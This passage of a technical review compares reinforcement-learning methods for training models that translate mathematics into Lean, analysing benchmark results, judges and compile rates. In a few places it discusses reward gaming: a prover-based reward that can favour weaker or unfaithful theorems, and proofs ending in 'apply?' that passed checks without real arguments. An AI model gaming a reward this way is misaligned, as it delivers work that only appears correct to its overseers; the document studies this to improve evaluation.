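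One of their case studies contains a more direct failure. The original states that a group homomorphism with trivial kernel is injective, and the fingerprint test accepted a translation that replaces groups with monoids, which need not have inverses. The monoid version is false, although Mohammad and Sheikh call the change a difference of convention. For example, one homomorphism from the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1} under maximum sends 0 to 0 and every positive integer to 1. Only 0 goes to the identity, but the map is not injective. A separate check of the types had to flag the error.

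### Training on a prover's successes

Yu and colleagues used proof in a second training stage, after GRPO. They sampled several translations of each problem, removed those that failed a compiler check or a check of meaning, and gave the rest to a prover. If the prover proved one translation and failed on another, they paired the two and marked the proved one as preferred. They then trained on these pairs with DPO for one pass over the data. The figures below are for one attempt per problem, with LeanScorer judging the meaning.

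| Version | miniF2F: compiles | miniF2F: both | Gaokao-Formal: compiles | Gaokao-Formal: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After GRPO | 92% | 69% | 88% | 45% |
| After DPO | 99% | 79% | 93% | 50% |

The compile rate rose on both sets, even though both statements in every pair had already compiled and the pairs therefore never directly rewarded compiling. A likely explanation is that the statements a prover can handle are simpler or closer to its training data, and such statements also compile more often. LeanScorer accepted a slightly larger share of the compiling statements after DPO (80% instead of 75% on miniF2F, and 54% instead of 51% on Gaokao-Formal), so the extra compiling statements were not mostly unfaithful by its standard. The finished system uses LeanScorer to choose which statements to prove. If LeanScorer also screened the DPO candidates, its acceptance rate is not an independent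 check.

A prover can catch some mistranslations. The arithmetic-sequence translation with the wrong summation range is false, so no prover can prove it, and this stage would count it as a failure. But a proof shows only that a statement is true, and some unfaithful statements are easy to prove. These include a theorem that assumes its conclusion, the tea-party theorem with its impossible hypothesis, and the swapped version of the extreme value theorem, which is too weak. Using provability alone, Mohammad and Sheikh detected 41.2% of the unfaithful statements in their test. They detected 62% of those with a dropped hypothesis, which often makes a theorem false, but only 18% of those with errors in the types.

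Whether preferring proved statements improves the translator depends on how hard the problems are for the prover. Suppose 90% of the translations that reach the prover are faithful, 5% are unfaithful and trivial to prove, and 5% are false. If the prover succeeds on 70% of the faithful ones, 7% of the proved statements are unfaithful, compared with 16% of the unproved ones, so preferring proved statements improves the translator. If it succeeds on only 14% of the faithful ones, 28% of the proved statements are unfaithful, compared with 6% of the unproved ones, and the same preference makes the translator worse. Yu and colleagues' prover has success rates close to these two on human-written statements from miniF2F and Gaokao-Formal. If the prover cannot prove any faithful translation of a problem, only an unfaithful one can be preferred.

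Checking meaning before running the prover reduces this danger by removing unfaithful candidates, but any it misses can still be proved and rewarded. Comparing each proved statement with a reference would be a more direct safeguard, but it would bring back the need for references.

*AIProver* combines proof and comparison in one reward for a system that writes both the theorem and its proof. The comparison uses BEq+ and gives half credit if only one direction succeeds. A complete proof of a theorem that matches the reference in one direction earns 0.60, while a fully matching theorem with an unfinished proof earns 0.50. The system can therefore gain by replacing a theorem it cannot prove with a weaker one that it can, although a complete proof of the right theorem earns at least 0.90.

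### Proof rates from English to finished proof

Yu and colleagues also measured how often a prover succeeds on statements from different sources. Each prover had 32 attempts per problem. These are the results for their own prover, Mathesis-Prover:

| Source of the Lean statements | miniF2F | Gaokao-Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 69.2% | 13.7% |
| Herald | 34.8% | 7.2% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 59.4% | 11.7% |
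| Mathesis after GRPO | 63.5% | 15.6% |
| Mathesis after DPO | 64.3% | 18.0% |

Mathesis did better than the two earlier translators with all four provers tested. Using Mathesis instead of Herald raised the miniF2F proof rate by 29.5 points, while replacing the weakest of the four provers with the strongest raised it by 11.5.

On Gaokao-Formal, the prover succeeded on 88 of the 488 machine-written statements and 67 of the human-written ones. The other three provers also scored 1.6 to 4.0 points higher on the DPO translator's statements than on the experts'. Yu and colleagues suggest that the provers may have had little training on statements in the experts' style, which spells out every premise, including the domains of functions and sequences. They also suggest that LeanScorer may have accepted some unfaithful statements that were easier to prove.

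The second explanation could account for the whole difference. About 6% of the statements that LeanScorer accepted in its own test were wrong. With six attempts per problem, it accepted a statement for 71% of Gaokao-Formal, or about 346 problems, and 6% of those is about 21, the size of the gap. This is an upper estimate, because it assumes that nearly all the wrong statements were easy to prove and that their faithful versions were too hard to prove. Reading the 88 proved statements would settle the question, but Yu and colleagues do not report doing so. They did exclude statements that conclude only `True`, as well as proofs that end in the search command `apply?`, which passed the check without containing a real argument.

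On miniF2F, three of the four provers proved a higher share of the human-written statements than of the machine translations, and the fourth proved the same share of both. Ospanov and colleagues found that many of miniF2F's official Lean statements are easier than the original problems, so this result does not show that the machine translations were worse.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger test. The 7-billion-parameter versions of StepFun-Formalizer and Kimina-Autoformalizer each translated the same 10,000 competition problems, and Kimina-Prover attempted each statement 16 times. It proved 4,940 of StepFun-Formalizer's statements and 4,549 of Kimina-Autoformalizer's. With this many problems, chance is very unlikely to explain the 3.9-point difference, and StepFun-Formalizer led in every area except inequalities. However, nobody checked whether the statements were faithful to the problems, so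 part of the lead could come from easier theorems. StepFun-Formalizer's training used BEq, which rejects a statement weaker than its reference, so a learned preference for weak statements is less likely than it would be with a reward for provability.

Unfaithful statements matter less if the goal is to train provers, since a proof of the wrong theorem can still be valid. Wu and colleagues translated about 256,000 problems, had Kimina-Prover attempt the resulting statements, and trained small provers on the proofs that Lean accepted. Two translations per problem from Kimina gave 112,121 distinct proved statements, while one from each translator gave 120,602. Given 32 attempts per problem, the provers trained on these two sets solved 45.4% and 46.4% of FormalMATH-Lite, respectively, a difference of about four problems.

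## Comparisons with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning can replace supervised fine-tuning or follow it. Two experiments that used it as a replacement had opposite results. Most groups that used it after fine-tuning report a gain, but in one study the gain disappeared when both stages used the same problems. Rankings of different groups' finished autoformalizers are harder to interpret because the systems also differ in base model, training data and prompt.

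The table lists only controlled comparisons, in which one group tested a fine-tuned translator and a reinforcement-learning version built on the same model. Most figures are the percentage of problems whose translation passed both the compiler check and a judge, using one attempt unless the row gives another number. Wu and colleagues instead measured matches under BEq, and Shebzukhov measured back-translation similarity.

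| Use of reinforcement learning | Source | Starting model | Test | Fine-tuning only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instead of fine-tuning | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Textbook problems | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Instead of fine-tuning | Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Textbook problems, 16 attempts | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Instead of fine-tuning | Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gaokao-Formal | 41.0 | 28.1 |
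| Instead of fine-tuning | Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | PutnamBench | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| After, on new problems | Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gaokao-Formal | 41.0 | 51.4 |
| After, 30% reused problems | Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gaokao-Formal | 41.0 | 48.6 |
| After, all problems reused | Su and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Gaokao-Formal | 41.0 | 40.6 |
| After, all problems reused | Wu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average of three benchmarks | 25.8 | 30.3 |
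| After | *ReForm* | Qwen3-8B | PutnamBench | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| After | *ReForm* | Qwen3-8B | miniF2F | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| After | Huang and colleagues | RAutoformalizer | Textbook problems | 6.2 | 11.9 |
| After | Fang and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | ProofNet | 9.8 | 19.2 |
| After, on new problems | Shebzukhov | Qwen3.5-2B | PutnamBench (similarity, at most 1) | 0.42 | 0.56 |

### Reinforcement learning in place of fine-tuning

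Huang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 25,200 Lean Workbook pairs and another with GRPO on the 859 English statements in miniF2F and ProofNet. They tested both on 1,000 problems from uproof, their own collection of 5,273 proof problems from 14 undergraduate textbooks.

The GRPO translator led by 21 problems with one attempt, which could be chance, and by 124 with sixteen attempts, which is too large a lead to be chance. The fine-tuned translator compiled slightly more often with one attempt (20.4% against 18.6%), but the judge accepted only 37% of its compiling outputs, compared with 52% for the GRPO translator. Fine-tuning on contest problems seems to have taught the model to write valid Lean about university mathematics, but not to express that mathematics correctly.

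DeepSeek-Math-7B, which needed a brief warm-up on 1,000 pairs, showed the same pattern with smaller differences. GRPO scored 8.6% against 7.8% with one attempt and 27.2% against 22.5% with sixteen.

Su and colleagues got the opposite result with Qwen3-8B. On Gaokao-Formal, fine-tuning on 20,000 pairs beat GRPO alone by 12.9 points with one attempt and by 30.7 points with eight (70.9% against 40.2%). On PutnamBench, GRPO alone produced more statements that compiled than fine-tuning (36.1% against 28.5%), but fewer that the judge rated faithful.

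Both groups made two fine-tuning passes over their data with the same peak learning rate, so these settings do not explain the disagreement, though several other differences might.

One difference between the studies is how closely the training problems resembled the test problems. Lean Workbook consists mostly of contest problems, while 371 of the 859 GRPO problems were ProofNet's undergraduate exercises. About 42% of uproof comes from three textbooks that ProofNet also uses: Artin's *Algebra*, Dummit and Foote's *Abstract Algebra*, and Stein and Shakarchi's *Complex Analysis*. Reinforcement learning therefore used more relevant problems than fine-tuning did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. In Su and colleagues' study, both methods drew on the same four collections, and fine-tuning performed better.

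Some exercises may appear in both ProofNet and uproof. If all 371 ProofNet exercises did, they would make up 7% of uproof, or about 70 of the 1,000 test problems. That could account for the 21-problem lead with one attempt, but not the 124-problem lead with sixteen.

Huang and colleagues' results on miniF2F only partly fit this explanation. Their GRPO translators were trained on the miniF2F problems themselves, without the Lean versions. This hardly helped Qwen2.5-Coder, which scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the copy fine-tuned on contest pairs. DeepSeek-Math scored 59.6% with GRPO and 48.8% with supervised fine-tuning.

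The two groups also count repeated attempts differently. Su and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the eight outputs is faithful. Huang and colleagues send the judge only the first output that compiles, so extra attempts help only by producing a statement that compiles. Suppose five of a translator's sixteen outputs compile. If each of the five independently has a one-third chance of being faithful, the first is faithful 33% of the time, but at least one is faithful 87% of the time. If each has a one-half chance, the figures are 50% and 97%. A large lead under Huang and colleagues' rule can therefore shrink under Su and colleagues' rule, so the sixteen-attempt result might have been much closer if it had been counted that way.

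A third difference is what the starting model could already write. A reference translation can show a model a Mathlib name it has never produced, whereas GRPO can only reinforce names that appear in the model's own samples. With eight attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen3-8B wrote at least one statement that compiled for 40.2% of Gaokao-Formal problems. GRPO alone raised this to 69.3%, and fine-tuning raised it to 92.3%. This fits the idea that examples supply vocabulary that a model is slow to find through exploration, although Qwen2.5-Coder also started low on the textbook problems and still did better with GRPO than with fine-tuning.

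Su and colleagues suggest that their GRPO run was too short, since its reward was still rising at the end. That may be true, but Huang and colleagues beat fine-tuning after scoring only about a twelfth as many outputs. Huang and colleagues used much smaller batches, however, so they may have updated the model more often. Su and colleagues also suggest that the compiler gate made their model learn syntax before meaning. Huang and colleagues' reward has the same gate, so the gate alone cannot explain the difference between the two results either.

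The studies also used judges differently. Su and colleagues used the same judge for the reward and the test, which should have favored GRPO if it favored either method. Huang and colleagues tested with a different judge from the one used for the reward, and on the textbook problems, changing the test judge nearly erased their translator's one-attempt lead over RAutoformalizer. They don't report regrading their comparison of GRPO with their own fine-tuned models, so the small one-attempt leads in that comparison may also depend on the judge.

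Neither group varied these factors one at a time. A useful experiment would be to fine-tune a model on its own outputs for the same 859 problems, keeping only those that the same compiler and judge accept. If that model matched the GRPO translator, the benefit would come from the problems and the judge's feedback, not from how GRPO uses them.

Huang and colleagues' result shows that a translator can learn a good deal without references. Their method saves the work of producing 25,200 Lean statements, but it still depends on outside knowledge, because DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, determines which compiling outputs earn a reward.

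### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Su and colleagues designed their study mainly to test whether supervised fine-tuning and GRPO should share problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs and then ran GRPO three times from that model, each time on about 16,000 problems. The first run used only new problems, the second mixed about 4,800 problems from the fine-tuning set with 11,200 new ones, and the third used only problems from the fine-tuning set. The settings were otherwise identical.

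On Gaokao-Formal, GRPO added 10.4 points with new problems, 7.6 with the mixture and nothing with reused problems. The three runs ranked in the same order on PutnamBench, where they scored 23.6%, 22.9% and 14.7%, compared with 14.3% for the fine-tuned model.

Su and colleagues attribute this to reward saturation. After fine-tuning, the model may already translate the reused problems well, so its eight outputs earn nearly equal rewards and GRPO has little to reinforce. Their settings would strengthen this effect because they did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. Suppose seven outputs for a familiar problem score 1.0 and one scores 0.9. The mean is 0.9875, so the advantages are +0.0125 and −0.0875. On a new problem with four scores of 1.0 and four of 0, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, so the new problem changes the model much more.

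The training curves do not fully support this account. If familiarity pushed rewards toward the maximum, the run with only reused problems should have had the highest average reward, but the run with 30% reused problems did. The curves do show that runs with more reused problems had lower entropy, meaning the model's choice of each next token was less varied. Eight near-identical outputs receive near-identical rewards, so a lack of variety could remove the training signal even when the rewards are well below the maximum.

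Su and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that new problems make the training data more diverse. Over both stages, the model trained on about 36,000 different problems in the first run, 31,200 in the second and 20,000 in the third. If the gain were proportional to the number of new problems, the mixture would have kept 70% of the full gain. It kept 73% on Gaokao-Formal and 92% on PutnamBench. Only the Gaokao-Formal result closely fits the diversity explanation, but with one run per condition, neither result is strong evidence.

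The diversity explanation also affects how to interpret the 10.4-point gain. The fine-tuned model had trained on 20,000 problems, and the best GRPO model on 36,000. The 16,000 additional problems all had reference translations, because the judge needed them to compute the reward, so Su and colleagues could also have used them for fine-tuning. They did not report such a run, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning and how much from the additional problems. GRPO produced no improvement in the only run without additional problems.

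Each condition also had only one training run, so the variation between random seeds, which can be a point or more, is unknown. The difference of about ten points between new and reused problems is probably real, since it appears on both benchmarks. The difference between 0% and 30% reused problems is 2.8 points on Gaokao-Formal and 0.7 on PutnamBench, which is too small to show which is better. Keeping the two sets of problems separate is still sensible, since it has no downside if enough problems are available.

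### A gain on reused problems

Wu and colleagues reused all 5,800 problems from their reasoning traces for GRPO, and StepFun-Formalizer-7B still gained 4.5 points on average. Their training differed from Su and colleagues' run with reused problems in several ways:

| | Su and colleagues, all problems reused | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | Lean statements only | Eight-step reasoning, then the statement |
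| Reward | Compiler, then a graded judge | BEq match with the reference |
| Outputs per problem | 8 | 32 |
| Groups with equal rewards | No filter listed | Discarded |
| KL weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Outputs sampled | About 128,000 | About 460,000 |
| Change in score | −0.4 points (Gaokao-Formal) | +4.5 points (average) |

The average reward at the start of GRPO was 0.232, so more than three-quarters of the model's outputs earned nothing, even though it had just trained on these problems. The strictness of BEq and the more varied statements that result from written reasoning probably both kept the reward low. At a success rate of 23.2%, a group of 32 outputs almost always contains both successes and failures. The average reward rose to 0.347 over 450 steps.

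This result fits a modified version of the saturation hypothesis, in which reused problems remain useful as long as the model's outputs for them still earn different rewards. It fits the diversity explanation less well, because GRPO improved the model without new problems. But no experiment has changed the reward or removed the reasoning while keeping the reused problems, so we cannot tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

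The 4.5-point gain is less general than it looks, for two reasons. The average weights each benchmark by its number of problems, so FormalMATH-Lite, which comes from the same collection as most of the training problems, accounts for 61% of the average. BEq was also both the reward and the test metric, and a translator can raise its BEq score partly by writing more like the references.

*ReForm* used a more direct method to avoid saturation. Before GRPO, the fine-tuned model translated each candidate problem eight times, and the team selected 2,048 problems with a wide range of success rates. The paper does not report how many of these were also in the fine-tuning data, so it is unclear where the result falls on Su and colleagues' scale from new to reused problems.

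The gains from reinforcement learning were larger on harder problems. On PutnamBench, the 7.9-point gain amounts to about 51 of 644 problems, more than chance would easily produce. On miniF2F, the 2.5-point gain amounts to six of 244 problems, and on ProofNet, the rise from 62.3% to 65.6% amounts to six of 186. Either of these smaller gains could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model already translated 85.2% of miniF2F successfully, so it also had less room to improve there.

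### One attempt and several attempts

Gains from reinforcement learning after fine-tuning often shrink when a translator has several attempts. With new problems, Su and colleagues' model gained 10.4 points on Gaokao-Formal with one attempt but 1.8 with eight, from 70.9% to 72.7%. When Huang and colleagues applied GRPO to the fine-tuned RAutoformalizer, the gain on the textbook problems was 5.7 points with one attempt, 1.9 with eight and 1.3 with sixteen.

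Training that makes existing successes more frequent helps most when the user takes a single output. If a fine-tuned model translates a problem correctly 20% of the time and GRPO raises this to 50%, the chance of success with one attempt rises by 30 points. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises by only about 16 points, from 83% to over 99%. If the model never translates a problem correctly, GRPO has no success to reinforce, and both chances stay at zero.

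GRPO also raised RAutoformalizer's compile rate from 14.1% to 20.1% with one attempt, but lowered it from 65.2% to 53.4% with sixteen. After training, the model's statements compiled more often on some problems and no longer compiled at all on others. Its final score with sixteen attempts still rose slightly because the judge accepted a larger share of the statements it graded.

PutnamBench is an exception. Su and colleagues' gain there was 9.3 points with one attempt and 8.8 with eight. The eight-attempt gain means about 59 more problems had at least one acceptable translation. The fine-tuned model had failed all eight attempts on nearly two-thirds of these harder problems, which left far more room for new successes. Some of these successes may come from the 16,000 additional training problems and not from GRPO.

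Huang and colleagues conclude that GRPO helps most when a model has not been extensively fine-tuned beforehand. Their results with sixteen attempts support this: GRPO brought plain Qwen2.5-Coder to 33.6% and the already fine-tuned RAutoformalizer to 25.7%. With one attempt, however, RAutoformalizer did better, at 11.9% against 9.6%. The two translators also come from different base models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of earlier fine-tuning.

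### Mathesis and Kimina-Autoformalizer

Mathesis began as a copy of Kimina-Autoformalizer, so comparing the two is close to testing one model before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt on Gaokao-Formal, Mathesis scored 45% after GRPO and Kimina-Autoformalizer scored 21% in Yu and colleagues' test. When Su and colleagues repeated the comparison, Mathesis led by much less, 49.8% to 44.6%.

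Su and colleagues do not say whether their copy of Mathesis included the DPO stage, which had raised the original's score to 50%. The 22-point improvement that Yu and colleagues emphasize, 71% versus 49%, is with six attempts.

Much of the difference comes from Kimina's compile rate (50% in the first test, 84% in the second), which does not depend on the judge or threshold. The prompt may have lowered it in the first test, where Yu and colleagues gave Kimina the same general instructions as models such as GPT-4o but gave Mathesis a Lean template with the imports already written. With six attempts, Kimina's compile rate in that test rose to 91%, so most of its failures were on problems for which another attempt compiled. An unfamiliar prompt could cause such sporadic failures.

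In Yu and colleagues' test, 42% of Kimina's compiling outputs also satisfied LeanScorer. If 84% of its outputs had compiled and that share had stayed the same, Kimina would have scored about 35% by a rough calculation, and it would have trailed the GRPO-trained Mathesis by 10 points instead of 24.

The judge and its threshold could account for the rest. A translation needed a score of 0.6 from LeanScorer in the first test and 0.7 from Gemini in the second, but the two scales are unrelated, so 0.7 is not necessarily the stricter threshold.

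The choice of threshold can even reverse the ranking of two translators. Suppose 40 of translator A's 100 compiling outputs score 0.9, 30 score 0.65 and 30 score 0.2. For translator B, the counts are 50, 5 and 45. At a threshold of 0.6, 70 of A's outputs pass and 55 of B's. At 0.7, 40 of A's pass and 50 of B's. The ranking reverses because A writes many statements with small defects, which count as successes only at the lower threshold.

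Random mistakes by a judge have a more limited effect. Suppose a judge accepts a share a of unfaithful outputs and rejects a share r of faithful ones, and both rates are the same for two translators that compile equally often. The measured gap between the translators is then the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − r. With a = 20% and r = 10%, a 10-point gap appears as 7 points. These mistakes can hide an improvement, but a judge can exaggerate one only if its error rates differ between the two translators, for example because it accepts more unfaithful outputs when they are written in one translator's style.

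The same translator can score quite differently under different judges and test conditions, as Kimina's results on PutnamBench show. *ReForm* reports that 69.7% of Kimina's outputs compiled and 25.1% also passed the judge, Qwen3-235B. Su and colleagues, who used Gemini as the judge, report 53.5% and 36.8%. Their final score was higher despite the lower compile rate because Gemini accepted 69% of the compiling outputs, while Qwen3-235B accepted only 36%. A ten-point difference between scores from two papers is therefore very weak evidence that one translator is better than another.

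### Comparing finished systems

A translator's lead over its competitors can come from any stage of its training. For two translators, the published numbers are enough to separate the lead they had before reinforcement learning from what reinforcement learning added.

On PutnamBench, the 8-billion-parameter translator from *ReForm* led Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B by 6.5 points before reinforcement learning and 14.4 points after. On ProofNet, it led by 15.0 points before and 18.3 after. Most of its ProofNet lead came from the fine-tuning data and the format of drafts and critiques.

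By contrast, nearly all of StepFun-Formalizer-7B's lead over Kimina-Autoformalizer appeared during reinforcement learning. Averaged over the three benchmarks and weighted by the number of problems, Kimina-Autoformalizer's BEq score is 25.0%, while StepFun's model scored 25.8% before GRPO and 30.3% after it. The two may have been so close before GRPO because the fine-tuning of StepFun's model relied heavily on statements that Kimina-Autoformalizer generated.

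A translator trained with reinforcement learning does not always beat one trained without it. Wu and colleagues also tested LeanFormalizer, whose developers released one version trained with fine-tuning and another with PPO. The PPO version scored about the same as the fine-tuned one on FormalMATH-Lite (18.7% against 18.9%) but worse on ProverBench (12.4% against 18.4%) and CombiBench (0.1% against 4.8%). The cause is unclear without details of the two training runs.

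Su and colleagues' best model illustrates how much the training data matter. It scored 51.4% on Gaokao-Formal, ahead of both Mathesis and Kimina, but 23.6% on PutnamBench, well behind Kimina's 36.8%, even though Kimina was trained with expert iteration rather than GRPO. The external models had larger and more specialized training sets and sampled at a lower temperature, which usually helps with a single attempt. Differences in training data and sampling temperature can change scores by at least as much as a ten-point gain from reinforcement learning.

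### Why the compile-consistency gap can widen

Papers often report the compile-consistency gap, which is the share of outputs that compile minus the share that compile and are judged faithful. In Su and colleagues' study, the gap on Gaokao-Formal widened from 20.8 to 26.2 points after GRPO on new problems, but the share of faithful outputs also rose by 10.4 points. The wider gap therefore does not necessarily mean that the model learned to satisfy the compiler at the expense of meaning.

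If C is the compile rate and p is the share of compiling outputs that are faithful, the gap is C(1 − p). It grows whenever C rises and p stays the same. Here C rose from 61.8% to 77.6%, and p stayed at 66%. The same numbers for other translators show how misleading the gap can be:

| Translator, on Gaokao-Formal | Compiles | Compiles and judged faithful | Gap | Faithful share of compiling outputs |
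|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.9% | 10.2% | 9.7 | 51% |
| GRPO alone | 50.9% | 28.1% | 22.8 | 55% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 61.8% | 41.0% | 20.8 | 66% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on new problems | 77.6% | 51.4% | 26.2 | 66% |
| Mathesis | 84.1% | 49.8% | 34.3 | 59% |
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 84.2% | 44.6% | 39.6 | 53% |

The untrained model is the worst translator, but it has the smallest gap between the share of its translations that compile and the share that are faithful. Only 19.9% of its translations compile, so its gap cannot exceed 19.9 points, however bad they are. The gap is easiest to interpret when two translators compile about equally often, as Mathesis and Kimina do. Mathesis's gap is 5.3 points smaller than Kimina's, which is the sum of its lead in the faithful share and a 0.1-point difference in compile rate.

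The faithful share p is a better indicator than the gap, although it also falls when a translator's output starts to compile on harder problems. On PutnamBench, GRPO alone and fine-tuning followed by GRPO on new problems had almost the same gap (24.2 and 24.3 points), but their faithful shares were 33% and 49%. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the GRPO translator had a smaller gap than the fine-tuned one on the textbook problems (9.0 points against 12.9) and a higher faithful share.
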